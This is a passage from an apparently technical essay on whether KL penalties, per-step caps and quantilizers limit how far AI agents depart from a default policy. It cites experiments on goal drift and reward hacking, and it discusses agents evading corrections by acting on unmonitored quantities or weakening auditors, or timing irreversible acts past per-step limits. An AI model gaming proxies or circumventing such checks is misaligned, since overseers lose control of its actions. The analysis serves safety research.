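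The total divergence is again 50 nats, because KL divergence doesn't depend on the scale. If each step were a trading day, the agent would earn about 28% a year for 40 years. With 40,000 steps, the same 50 nats could multiply its wealth by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The reachable outcome can therefore grow very quickly with the horizon, even under a strict limit on total divergence.

Small improvements in per-step accuracy also compound when a single mistake fails the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows this for language models under the simplifying assumption that every step succeeds independently and with the same probability. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 69-step task half the time. At 99.9%, it completes a 693-step task half the time. This improvement has a KL cost of only 0.0067 nats per step, yet it raises the chance of completing the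 693-step task from less than one in a thousand to one in two. Real agents sometimes repair their mistakes, and some mistakes come in clusters, so these exact figures won't apply to them. But a long plan that almost always fails under the default may need only slightly more reliable steps to succeed.

### Limits on the probability of each action

KL divergence is an average, but even a limit on every single action allows large changes over many steps. Suppose no action may become more than 1.1 times as likely as under the default. The increases multiply from step to step, so over 100 steps a trajectory can become $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, times as likely. After 145 steps, the factor can exceed a million, which is enough to make an event certain that had a one-in-a-million chance under the default.

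An agent can use this allowance in full by discarding the worst 9% of its default options at each step and choosing among the rest in their usual proportions. With the normal steps from before, this moves the quantity by an average of 0.18 units per step, nearly twice the earlier push. Over 10,000 steps, the average total is 1,800 units, even though the rule sounds merely prudent.

The same problem affects quantilizers, because a quantilizer's guarantee covers only what it samples. Sampling whole 100-step plans from the top 1% makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as under the default, but sampling each action from the top 1% can make a plan $100^{100}$ times as likely. An action at the 99th percentile moves the quantity by 2.33 units, so a hundred of them in a row move it by 233. Under the default, the 99th percentile for a whole 100-step run is 23.3 units, and the probability of reaching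 233 is below $10^{-119}$.

Sampling whole plans avoids this, but it may also defeat the purpose of building the agent. Someone who wants an agent to cure a disease wants an outcome that the default behaviour would almost never produce, and a rule that permits only fairly ordinary plans excludes it. Limiting each action separately allows such outcomes, but it also allows harmful ones that are just as improbable.

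### Departures that cancel out

This arithmetic assumes that the agent keeps pushing in the same direction. If it picks a new direction at random at every step, it still departs by 0.005 nats each time and uses 50 nats over 10,000 steps, but the pushes mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the outcome rises only from 100 to about 100.5. If the agent holds each direction for 100 steps, its pushes typically add up to 100 units, about as far as the default behaviour wanders. If it holds each for 1,000 steps, they typically add up to about 316. They reach 1,000 only if it holds one direction throughout. Extreme outcomes therefore require a persistent goal, or at least a persistent bias, and whether AI agents have one is an empirical question.

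Some evidence suggests that small departures don't add up to extreme outcomes. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into bias, which is the error a model makes consistently, and variance, which is the error that differs from one attempt to the next. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". In the example of the steady push, if zero movement were the target, this share would fall from 50% after 100 steps to 1% after 10,000, because the square of the distance grows faster than the random spread. Hägele and colleagues instead found that the models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted, across science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk.

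Harder questions take longer, which alone could have produced this result, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew larger, their consistent error shrank faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance usually accumulates unless something corrects it. Averaging many answers removes variance, but an agent usually can't undo what it has done in the world and try again.

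But these experiments measure bias relative to the correct answer, so an agent that steadily pursues what its training rewards would show little bias on tasks where correct answers are rewarded. Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks had no meaningful flaw in the objective, and that with a badly specified objective the resulting bias could come to dominate. People who think small departures add up are worried about badly specified objectives. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the technical definition of incoherence differs from the ordinary meaning of the word, and that the results would not support conclusions about future alignment even if they had come out the other way. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a plausible explanation unrelated to the models would fit the experiments equally well. The results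 are evidence against assuming that every long run of an AI agent has a steady direction, but they are much weaker evidence about an agent whose training has rewarded a steady direction.

More direct evidence comes from experiments on "goal drift", in which an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal in its instructions. This is nearly the opposite of a steady push. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) followed agents over more than 100,000 tokens in environments with competing goals. All of them drifted to some extent, some much less than others. As the text grew longer, the agents also became more likely to repeat patterns from earlier in it.

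A year later, in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most leading models resisted this kind of pressure when told to maximise the profits of an invented hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. But when the researchers started them off with a record of a weaker agent that had lost its goal, many continued as that agent had instead of correcting course. Persistence seems to be improving, but it still depends on what is in the agent's context. The goal in these experiments also came from the instructions, so they show little about how long an agent would keep a goal it had picked up in training. *Inherited Goal Drift* warns that better persistence could increase the risk from deception, which is currently limited by agents' inability to hold a goal over long periods.

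An agent that pushes towards its goal only slightly more often than away from it may still reach an extreme outcome if the horizon is long. Suppose it pushes towards the goal in 55% of steps and away from it in 45%. The average push is then 0.01 instead of 0.1, so after 10,000 steps the agent has moved only 100 units, or one standard deviation. After a million steps it has moved 10,000 units, or ten standard deviations, which a consistent agent reaches in 10,000 steps. The inconsistent agent therefore needs a hundred times as many steps and, at 0.005 nats each, a hundred times as many nats. A total budget of 50 nats would stop it after 10,000 steps, but a per-step cap would not.

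A consistent bias doesn't require a goal. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) set up chains of language models in which each model received a text and produced a new version for the next. They tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Biases too small to matter in a single output could grow over the chain, although no model had the goal of making the text more positive or more toxic.

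### Environments that push back

However, Perez and colleagues found that the texts in the telephone game moved towards "attractors", states the chain tends to return to, and that the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. Many other systems also counteract change. Auditors correct accounts, competitors respond to a firm that gains market share, and a thermostat reverses a change in temperature.

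A small correction from the environment can greatly reduce how far the quantity moves. If the environment removes 1% of the quantity's distance from zero at each step, the agent's push of 0.1 moves the quantity only until the correction equals the push, at 10 units. After 10,000 steps, the agent has still used 50 nats, but the quantity is at 10 units instead of 1,000. The correction also keeps the default's standard deviation to about 7 units, instead of letting it grow to 100. With the same 50 nats, an agent could get the quantity to 71 units by using most of them in the last few hundred steps. That is ten of the default's standard deviations, as before, but the standard deviation no longer keeps growing with time, so here a total budget limits the outcome in absolute terms.

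Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, report a similar result for conversations. They measured, turn by turn, how far the output probabilities of three small or medium-sized models diverged from those of GPT-4.1, a stronger reference model. In one task, the models had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while the user asked for an increasingly informal one. In another, the models played customers with a fixed goal in a shop or at an airline. The divergence fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing. In the customer task, reminders of the goal lowered it by 6% to 12%.

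Dongre and colleagues conclude that restoring forces keep drift within bounds. Their main evidence is that when divergence was high in one turn, it tended to fall in the next. But this would happen even if the turns were independent, since an unusually high value is normally followed by a more ordinary one. In their regression, independent turns would give a slope of −1, and two of the models in the rewriting task had slopes of −1.05 and −1.43. The conversations were also short, with only eight turns in the rewriting task.

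The steady push also produces a stable divergence per turn. The agent in that example departs by 0.005 nats at every step, but the total still grows. To show that the environment cancels small departures, researchers would have to measure how far the agent has moved something in the world and find that that distance levels off.

An agent that seeks reward has reason to get around real corrections, either by working on quantities that nobody monitors or by weakening the corrections themselves. In the example, if the environment removes only 0.1% of the distance per step, the same push moves the quantity to 100 units instead of 10. Having an auditor check a tenth as many accounts might weaken a correction by that much. Growth also has natural limits, since no firm can hold more than its whole market, but such a limit doesn't prevent the outcome people fear if that outcome occurs before growth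 reaches the limit.

### Choices that cannot be divided

Some extreme outcomes depend on a single act, such as deleting the only copy of a database or publishing a secret. An agent can't spread such an act over many small pushes to reduce the total number of nats needed. Making a one-in-a-million action certain at a given step takes 13.8 nats at once. Under a cap of 0.005 nats, an agent could raise the probability of that action only to about one in 1,150, and the probability of heads in a coin toss from 50% to 55%.

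The best policy under a KL penalty may also concentrate its departures in a few places even when it could spread them out. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) examines language models that are trained without correct answers and rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own attempts. Changing the whole chain of reasoning incurs a penalty at every token, while changing just the final answer incurs it at only a few. The paper argues that the penalty therefore favours changing the answer and leaving the reasoning almost as it was. By the same argument, the best policy in a task with one decisive moment would depart from the default mostly at that moment.

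But an agent often has more than one chance to take a decisive action. If it has access to a database, it can delete it today, tomorrow or next month. If the default deletes the database with a probability of one in a million at each step, it does so at some point in about 1% of runs of 10,000 steps. Ensuring a deletion at some point in the run then takes only 4.6 nats, instead of 13.8 for a deletion at a particular step, because the agent can leave the timing largely to chance. The cap of 0.005 nats per step does little to prevent this. It still allows a deletion probability of 1 in 1,150 at each step, and at that rate the database survives 10,000 steps in fewer than 1 in 5,000 runs.

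An agent can also use small departures to reach a situation where the default is much more likely to take an action it usually avoids. Suppose the default almost never signs an exclusive contract with a supplier, but signs half the time once the firm buys nearly everything from that supplier. Small departures in everyday orders could bring the firm to that point, and the agent would then have an even chance of signing just by following the default. The total divergence would still reflect how rarely the default reaches that point, but signing would not exceed a per-step cap.

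The objection is strongest when a choice comes only once and the agent's earlier actions can't influence it. For such a choice, a cap of 0.005 nats per step keeps an action with a default probability of one in a million below a probability of one in a thousand, however long the agent runs. A total budget of 50 nats would let the agent take that action with certainty and still have 36 nats left for everything else.

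## The case that a price on departure limits the total

The agent in the steady-push examples had no reason to stop, because it either faced only a per-step cap or earned more reward with every push. But an agent that loses β units of reward for each nat of departure has to gain at least that much in return for the departure to be worthwhile. If only a limited amount of reward is available, only a limited number of nats can be worthwhile, however long the agent runs. A short proof makes this precise.

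### The most an agent will pay

The agent can always follow its default and pay no penalty. The best policy, written with a star, must therefore do at least as well after subtracting the penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_*[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P_*\,\|\,P_d)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_d[R],$$

where $R$ is the total reward of a trajectory. Rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_*\,\|\,P_d)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_*[R]-\mathbb{E}_d[R]}{\beta}.$$

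The total divergence is at most the gain in expected reward divided by β. If the reward of a whole trajectory lies between 0 and 10 and β = 0.5, the total is at most 20 nats, however many steps the agent takes. In the steady-push example, 20 nats can move the average outcome by at most 6.3 of the default's standard deviations. The bound also holds in a random environment, because the agent can follow its default there too.

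*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) contains an identity that makes the bound exact. It equates the amount by which any policy falls short of the best penalised score with β times that policy's summed KL divergence from the best policy. Applying this to the default gives

$$\mathbb{E}_*[R]-\mathbb{E}_d[R]=\beta\,\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(P_*\,\|\,P_d)+\mathrm{KL}(P_d\,\|\,P_*)\bigr].$$

For small departures, the two divergences are nearly equal, so the agent uses only about half the nats that the bound allows. In the earlier choice between A and B with β = 1, the agent gains 0.23 units of reward, and the two divergences are 0.11 and 0.12 nats.

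Training rarely finds the best policy, but the bound also holds for any policy that scores at least as well as the default after the penalty. Developers can check whether a policy meets this condition by measuring its reward and KL divergence. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves the identity for a single choice, such as a language model's choice of a complete answer. At β = 0.5, a model whose penalised score is 1 unit below the best possible has a divergence of 2 nats from the best policy.

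If an agent controls every transition, bounded reward also limits how much more likely any single trajectory can become, because the best policy reweights trajectories by exp(R/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same reweighting for language models. With rewards from 0 to 10 and β = 0.5, no trajectory can become more than $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as it is by default. An outcome with a default probability of one in a trillion therefore stays below one in 2,000, even if it receives the full reward of 10. In a random environment, bad luck can force the agent to depart repeatedly, so an unlucky trajectory may exceed this factor, but the average departure is still at most 20 nats.

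The bound has no effect if β is too small. Suppose the agent takes 100 steps and every available action has a default probability of at least 1%. Even if it always chose the rarest action, it would depart from the default by only 460 nats. At β = 0.01, the bound allows 1,000. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates that the penalty can reduce what an agent achieves by at most β times the number of steps times $\ln(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest default probability of any action. In this example, this limit is 4.6 units at β = 0.01 and 0.46 units at β = 0.001. When β is this small, the agent can do almost as well as one without a penalty.

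### When reward accrues at every step

The limit of 20 nats relies on a ceiling for the whole trajectory's reward. If the agent can instead earn up to $r_{\max}$ at each step, starting from zero, the possible gain grows with the horizon:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_*\,\|\,P_d)\;\le\;\frac{T\,r_{\max}}{\beta}.$$

With up to 0.1 units per step and β = 0.5, the bound is 20 nats for 100 steps and 2,000 nats for 10,000 steps. That is an average of 0.2 nats per step, forty times the cap of 0.005 nats that already let the steady push go arbitrarily far.

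So the same β can restrain one agent and not another. A coding agent that receives a single score for each finished program has a fixed ceiling on its reward, while a trading agent rewarded for each day's profit does not. But the coding agent gets a new allowance for departure with each program, so its total could reach 20,000 nats after a thousand programs. That total matters if the programs all run on the same company's systems. To limit the total over a year, developers would have to cap the year's reward, for example by giving no further reward once profit reaches a target.

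### Discounting

Many training methods give later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with γ slightly below one. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts about 1/23,000 as much as the same reward now, and an endless stream of 1 unit per step adds up to only $1/(1-\gamma)$ = 100 units.

This seems to restore a fixed ceiling, but the standard discounted objective shrinks the penalty by the same factor. With reward of up to 1 unit per step and β = 0.5, the proof then gives

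$$\mathbb{E}_*\!\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}_t\right]\le\frac{1}{\beta(1-\gamma)}=200.$$

This limits the discounted total of nats, to which late departures contribute little. An agent that departs by 0.5 nats at every step has a discounted total of 50, but its undiscounted total reaches 5,000 nats in the first 10,000 steps. Because the discount shrinks future reward and future penalties equally, the trade-off between them is the same at step 10,000 as at the start. *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value* (2022) proves the discounted form of the identity above for a uniform default. In that form, the factor $(1-\gamma)$ turns the sum into an average divergence per step, which can stay constant while the undiscounted total grows.

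Developers could discount only the reward and apply the full penalty β to every nat. The same proof would then show that the true total is at most 200 nats, however long the run. After about a thousand steps, the remaining reward would be discounted so heavily that the agent would almost return to its default. This requires the discount to run from a fixed starting date. If the agent instead replans at every step and discounts from the present, the reward ahead never becomes negligible.

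### What a total budget buys

Suppose the total divergence is at most $K$ nats, either because developers impose a budget or because the reward bound implies one. How likely can the agent make an event that is rare by default? Let $p$ be the default probability that the event happens at any time in the run, and $q$ its probability under the new policy. Sort all trajectories into those that include the event and those that don't. By the chain rule, the total divergence is the divergence between the two groups' probabilities plus the average divergence within the groups. The second part can't be negative, so

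$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;K.$$

The table gives the highest $q$ that satisfies this.

| Default probability over the run | Budget of 1 nat | Budget of 5 nats | Budget of 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 9.5% | 41% | 100% |
| One in a billion | 5.9% | 27% | 97% |
| One in a trillion | 4.3% | 20% | 74% |

The limits hold for any number of steps, which no per-step cap can guarantee, but they are loose for rare disasters. With one nat, an agent can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to about 6% by following its default in 94% of runs and causing the event in the rest. Making the event a thousand times rarer by default lowers that figure only to about 4%, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the default probability. Developers also have to know that probability for the whole run. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance at each step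 has about a one-in-a-thousand chance over a million steps, and one nat can raise that to 22%.

These figures assume an agent that devotes its whole budget to the disaster. Developers may worry more about an agent that pursues a slightly wrong reward and causes harm as a side effect. For this case, *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) interprets the KL penalty as protection against errors in the reward. In its analysis, an adversary sees the policy and then lowers the rewards, within limits that depend on β and the default. The adversary's most damaging choice lowers an action's reward by $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_d)$, which equals the penalty already applied to that action. So the penalised score is the reward the agent would still get in the worst case.

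The same mathematics limits the average error in a proxy reward. If $c$ is the amount by which the proxy overstates the true utility of a trajectory, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi\,\|\,P_d)+\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_d\!\left[e^{c/\beta}\right].$$

This holds for every positive β, so one can choose the value that gives the tightest limit. If the errors under the default are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 unit, the limit becomes $\sqrt{2K}$. The average overstatement is then at most 1.4 units for one nat and 6.3 units for 20 nats. This is a real safeguard, but it requires very large errors to be rare enough that the exponential has a finite average, and heavy-tailed errors violate that condition.

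### Capping each outcome

A quantilizer that samples whole policies from the top 37% of its default options also departs from the default by 1 nat in total. It makes no option more than $e$ (about 2.72) times as likely, so a one-in-a-billion disaster stays below three in a billion. A 1-nat limit on the total departure alone would allow a probability of 6%, about twenty million times higher.

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers while working at MIRI, an AI safety research institute. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her main guarantee: a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the default's expected cost, and one that samples from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. The proof takes one line. If $D(a)$ is the default probability of option $a$ and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer, then for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

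$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a),$$

where $q$ is now the fraction from which the quantilizer samples. Nobody has to know what the cost is. If disasters are rare and ordinary harm is small under the default, both remain limited under the quantilizer.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* considers this the important part of her work, because training with a KL penalty already keeps a model near a base policy. On this reading, quantilization suits developers who can specify a safe default but know nothing about the hidden costs except that they are never negative.

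By this standard, the priced agent with rewards from 0 to 10 and β = 0.5 has a very weak guarantee. If it controls every transition, its expected cost can be up to 485 million times the default's. To match the top-1% quantilizer's limit of 100 times, developers would have to raise β to about 2.2, which would also limit the total divergence to 4.6 nats.

The guarantee also covers delegation. An agent that seeks only a good enough result might still build another agent that maximises without restraint, since that would certainly produce one. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would avoid this if such delegation would be bizarre under its default behaviour. If the default builds a maximiser once in a million runs, the top-1% quantilizer does so at most once in ten thousand. But *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* warns that a quantilizer which builds a successor or modifies itself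 may still produce a maximiser, and suggests an extra penalty for gaining power.

### The price in usefulness

A smaller $q$ raises the average proxy score but weakens the guarantee. Suppose scores under the default follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the default's hidden cost averages 0.1. The guaranteed result is the average score minus the largest possible hidden cost, $0.1/q$.

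| Fraction sampled | Average score | Largest hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the default) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 10% | 17.5 | 1 | 16.5 |
| 3% | 22.7 | 3.3 | 19.3 |
| 1% | 26.7 | 10 | 16.7 |
| 0.1% | 33.7 | 100 | −66.3 |

Lowering q from 1% to 0.1% adds 7 units to the score and up to 90 to the hidden cost. *When to use quantilization* points out that unrestricted optimisation could give the best guarantee only if the score rose faster than 1/q as q fell, which it almost never does. If all options have nearly the same score, imitating the default is better than quantilization or unrestricted optimisation, because departing from the default gains almost nothing.

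To find the best fraction $q$, developers need to know how unreliable the proxy is. *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes measuring this on test cases drawn from the default behaviour and using the result to choose $q$, so that developers can optimise more when the proxy is more reliable. It measures the strength of optimisation by $-\log q$. It roughly estimates that a quantilizer sampling from the top 0.1% of human actions would be about as intelligent as a one-in-a-thousand person, which is useful but far from superhuman.

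*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee applies. It splits true performance into the explicit reward given to the agent and an implicit reward that the designers left out, and assumes that human demonstrations of the task lose at most $k$ units of implicit reward on average. If the implicit reward can be very negative but never positive, the best available guarantee comes from a quantilizer, whose expected true performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus $k/q$. If implicit losses are limited but gains aren't, either plain optimisation or plain imitation guarantees more. If neither is limited, only imitation guarantees anything, because a quantilizer might stop doing something whose huge benefits nobody had noticed.

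That last case may be common. Ordinary actions can have large good and bad consequences that cancel out on average under the default. A quantilizer might still cause most of the harm, but without the benefits that offset it. MIRI lists this among the situations in which quantilizers perform poorly.

### Costs that add up over time

Taylor's guarantee covers a single choice, such as choosing a whole policy. Doing so directly is rarely practical because an agent has to respond to events, but limiting each action separately lets the increases allowed at each step multiply. Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to Markov decision processes, in which each action affects the next state, and found an approach between these two options.

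In her version, every state carries a hidden penalty. The agent knows only that this penalty averages at most 1 under the default, and it prepares for the worst case. The worst case puts the whole penalty on the state whose share of visits has grown by the largest factor. The agent therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\eta\,\max_s\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_d(s)},$$

where $Z_\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state $s$, $Z_d(s)$ is the same share under the default, $R$ is here the average reward over those visits, and η sets how much the penalty matters. Small departures that steadily lead to an unusual state would raise its ratio, even if every action along the way looked ordinary. Kosoy showed that a computer can find the best policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so planning with this restraint isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary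 planning.

Her result assumes that the hidden costs belong to single states and add up over time. A thought experiment about quantilizers shows how this assumption can fail. A trading agent buys or sells one share each minute, and by default does either with equal probability. Another computer records the trades as zeros and ones and, after a million of them, runs the record as a program. The agent could write a dangerous program through its choice of trades, even though each trade is at most twice as likely as by default. If a state contains only the share price and the agent's holdings, no penalty on states can represent this danger. If a state contains the full record of trades, the ratio becomes enormous and the method works, but there are then more states than any computer could list.

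Some evidence supports measuring departure by the states an agent visits instead of the actions it takes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) trained agents with a proxy reward in several simulated environments, where training without a penalty always led to reward hacking, meaning a high proxy reward with poor true results. In simulations of glucose monitoring and pandemic control, penalties on action probabilities never improved on the base policy's true reward, even at the best strength tested. The paper's theory supports a penalty on the distribution of visited states, using the χ² divergence, which punishes large ratios more heavily than KL divergence. In the experiments, χ² penalties did about as well as KL penalties or better. State penalties are harder to apply because training has to estimate how often the agent visits each state.

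### Quantilizers in practice

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a proxy reward that an agent can exploit. In a version of Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach the finish as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewards being further to the right at each moment. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay up and travel forwards, but the proxy rewards leaning forwards. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward subtracts a penalty for doing this.

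Carey used recordings of people playing each game, with 901 attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. He ranked the attempts by proxy reward and trained networks to imitate the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%. He compared these networks with one that imitated all attempts and with an agent that maximised the proxy.

All three maximisers exploited their proxy rewards. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the Hopper robot leaned forwards and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers achieved higher true reward than the maximisers in every environment. But only the top-1% quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat imitation, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

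Quantilizers did best in Hopper, even though the guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, where the implicit reward can never be positive. Carey notes that the networks were trained on only a sample of human play and reproduced the selected attempts imperfectly. The top 1% of the Video Pinball recordings is only about four games, which is very little to learn from. The experiments support staying near human behaviour when the proxy is bad, but they give little reason to prefer quantilization to imitation.

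### Whether useful work fits within the limit

A limit on improbable outcomes also excludes improbable successes, as the earlier example of curing a disease showed. If the default would find the cure once in a billion runs, an agent must depart from the default by about 9.7 nats to find it half the time. A limit that allows this would also let the agent raise the probability of a disaster that is equally unlikely under the default to one half.

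A ratio cap protects better if disasters are much rarer than successes under the default. To raise the cure's probability from one in a billion to one half, developers would need to allow a factor of 500 million. That factor could also raise a disaster's probability from one in a trillion to one in 2,000, or from one in a billion to one half. The protection comes from the gap between the default probabilities of success and disaster, and developers can't widen that gap by tightening the cap.

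The gap may be wide for routine work. Suppose the default completes a task in 10% of runs and causes a disaster in one run in a billion. A quantilizer that samples from the top 20% can complete the task in half of runs and cause a disaster in at most five runs in a billion. A KL budget of about 0.51 nats, just large enough for the same success rate, could let the probability of disaster reach 3%. So a strict limit can permit useful work, as long as the default is already fairly good at it.

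*when to use quantilization* lists further conditions. A modest improvement on the human demonstrators must be enough, and the designers must have put everything important into the score or the demonstrations. The agent must not reduce rare, unnoticed benefits, and the score must rise enough to justify departing from the default. For more ambitious work, developers could first train a default that succeeds more often, but they would then have to show that it is as safe as the old one.

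Planning a long task in stages could make quantilization more practical while keeping the limit on whole plans. *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests choosing the first action according to how often it appears among the permitted whole plans, then choosing each later action given the earlier ones. This gives each plan the same probability as sampling a whole plan at once. A commenter doubts that this works outside simple cases, because exact ways to split up the space of plans are rare, and with approximate ones, likely actions may again combine into an unlikely plan.

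Even if a limit works, developers would have to leave it in place. Another commenter on the same post expects them to be constantly tempted to allow slightly more optimisation than before. Each relaxation would bring some benefit and do little visible harm, and the developers might only notice afterwards that they had gone too far.

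## The case that heavy-tailed rewards defeat a divergence limit

The penalty on departure in the previous section works because the agent can gain only a limited amount of reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a heavy-tailed proxy reward, meaning that under the default policy the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. They prove that an agent can then raise its average proxy reward as high as it likes while its total KL divergence from the default shrinks towards zero. Its true utility may be no better than the default's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

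### A small chance of an enormous reward

Let $G(t)$ be the probability that the reward exceeds $t$ under the default. The reward is heavy-tailed if $e^{at}G(t)$ grows without limit as $t$ increases, for every positive $a$. $G(t)$ is then larger than $e^{-at}$ once $t$ is large enough, however small $a$ is.

For simplicity, let the default's average reward be zero. To raise it by $c$, Kwa and colleagues choose a threshold $t$ far above $c$ and build a new distribution that gives rewards above $t$ a total probability of $c/t$. Rewards below $t$ share the remaining probability, and the relative probabilities within each group stay the same.

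The rewards above $t$ average more than $t$, so they add more than $(c/t)\times t=c$ to the new average. The rewards below $t$ add almost nothing, because their average approaches zero as $t$ grows. The new average is therefore at least about $c$.

The divergence depends only on how the total probability of each group has changed:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{c/t}{G(t)}+\Bigl(1-\frac{c}{t}\Bigr)\ln\frac{1-c/t}{1-G(t)}.$$

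As $t$ grows, the second term goes to zero. The first term is less than $\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{1}{G(t)}$. For any positive $a$, $G(t)$ eventually exceeds $e^{-at}$, so $\ln\frac{1}{G(t)}$ is less than $at$ and the first term is less than $ac$. Since $a$ can be arbitrarily small, the first term also goes to zero, and so does the KL divergence, which is Theorem 1 of the paper.

The table shows the cost of this construction for $c=10$ and three default distributions. Rewards exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ under the power law and $e^{-t}$ under the exponential. The normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1.

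| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL, power law | KL, exponential | KL, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats | 500 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 nats | 10 nats | 50,000 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats | 5,000,000 nats |

The average reward rises by about 15 units under the power law and by 10 under the other two. For the exponential and normal distributions, shifting the whole distribution upwards gains 10 units with the fewest nats, 7.6 for the exponential and 50 for the normal. The power law has no such minimum, because raising the threshold always reduces the number of nats needed.

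An agent that loses β units per nat of divergence therefore has no best policy here. Whatever policy it follows, another one earns more reward at a lower control cost. Reweighting each trajectory by exp(R/β) also fails, because the normalising sum is infinite. The total divergence still can't exceed the gain divided by β, but this is no restriction when the gain has no limit.

The penalty can also fail when the reward has a light tail. With an exponential reward that averages 1 by default, the agent has no best policy if β is 1 or less. But the KL divergence then grows along with the reward, so developers who watch it would notice, whereas under a heavy tail it can stay near zero.

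### The same result for whole texts

Theorem 3 extends the argument to language models, assuming that each token only adds to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues raise the probability of every text whose reward exceeds the threshold by one factor and lower the probability of all others by another. They construct a policy that produces exactly this distribution by giving each next token the probability it has, under this distribution, among texts that begin the same way.

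The proof limits the KL divergence of the whole trajectory, and the average divergence per step can only be smaller. Adding up the steps correctly, or replacing a per-step cap with a strict total budget, therefore doesn't help. Measuring the states an agent visits instead of its actions, as *Correlated Proxies* recommends, doesn't help by itself either, since a KL penalty on visited states has the same weakness, as Kwa and colleagues point out.

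KL divergence averages over the situations the agent reaches, so it gives little weight to what the agent does after starting on a one-in-a-million path. A divergence cap that applies separately in every situation also limits those later steps. It can block an extreme reward that requires many unusual steps in a row, but not one that a single action can bring.

### The light-tailed contrast

For rewards with tails at least as light as a normal distribution's, a small divergence allows only a small gain. A reward with default mean μ is sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ² if the average of $e^{\lambda(r-\mu)}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every λ. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that any policy then satisfies

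$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_d[r]\;\le\;\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_d)}.$$

With σ = 1, this matches the earlier limit of $\sqrt{2K}$ for normally distributed errors, so a budget of 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most 0.2 units. Mroueh emphasises that this limit comes from the reward's tail under the default. A better training algorithm therefore can't exceed it, though the gain can be larger if the tail is fatter.

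A similar limit holds for any reward between −M and M, with M in place of σ. Mroueh considers such bounds unrealistic for most reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. These networks usually end in a linear layer, which can output any number.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) offer a way to estimate, before training, the largest possible gain. They draw answers from the default, score them, and calculate how the average reward would change if each answer's weight were multiplied by exp(r/β). The estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, provided that exp(r/β) has a finite average, which it doesn't under a heavy tail. But any actual sample has a finite average, so the method would still return an ordinary-looking number, and developers couldn't tell from it that the true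 limit is infinite.

### What happens to true utility

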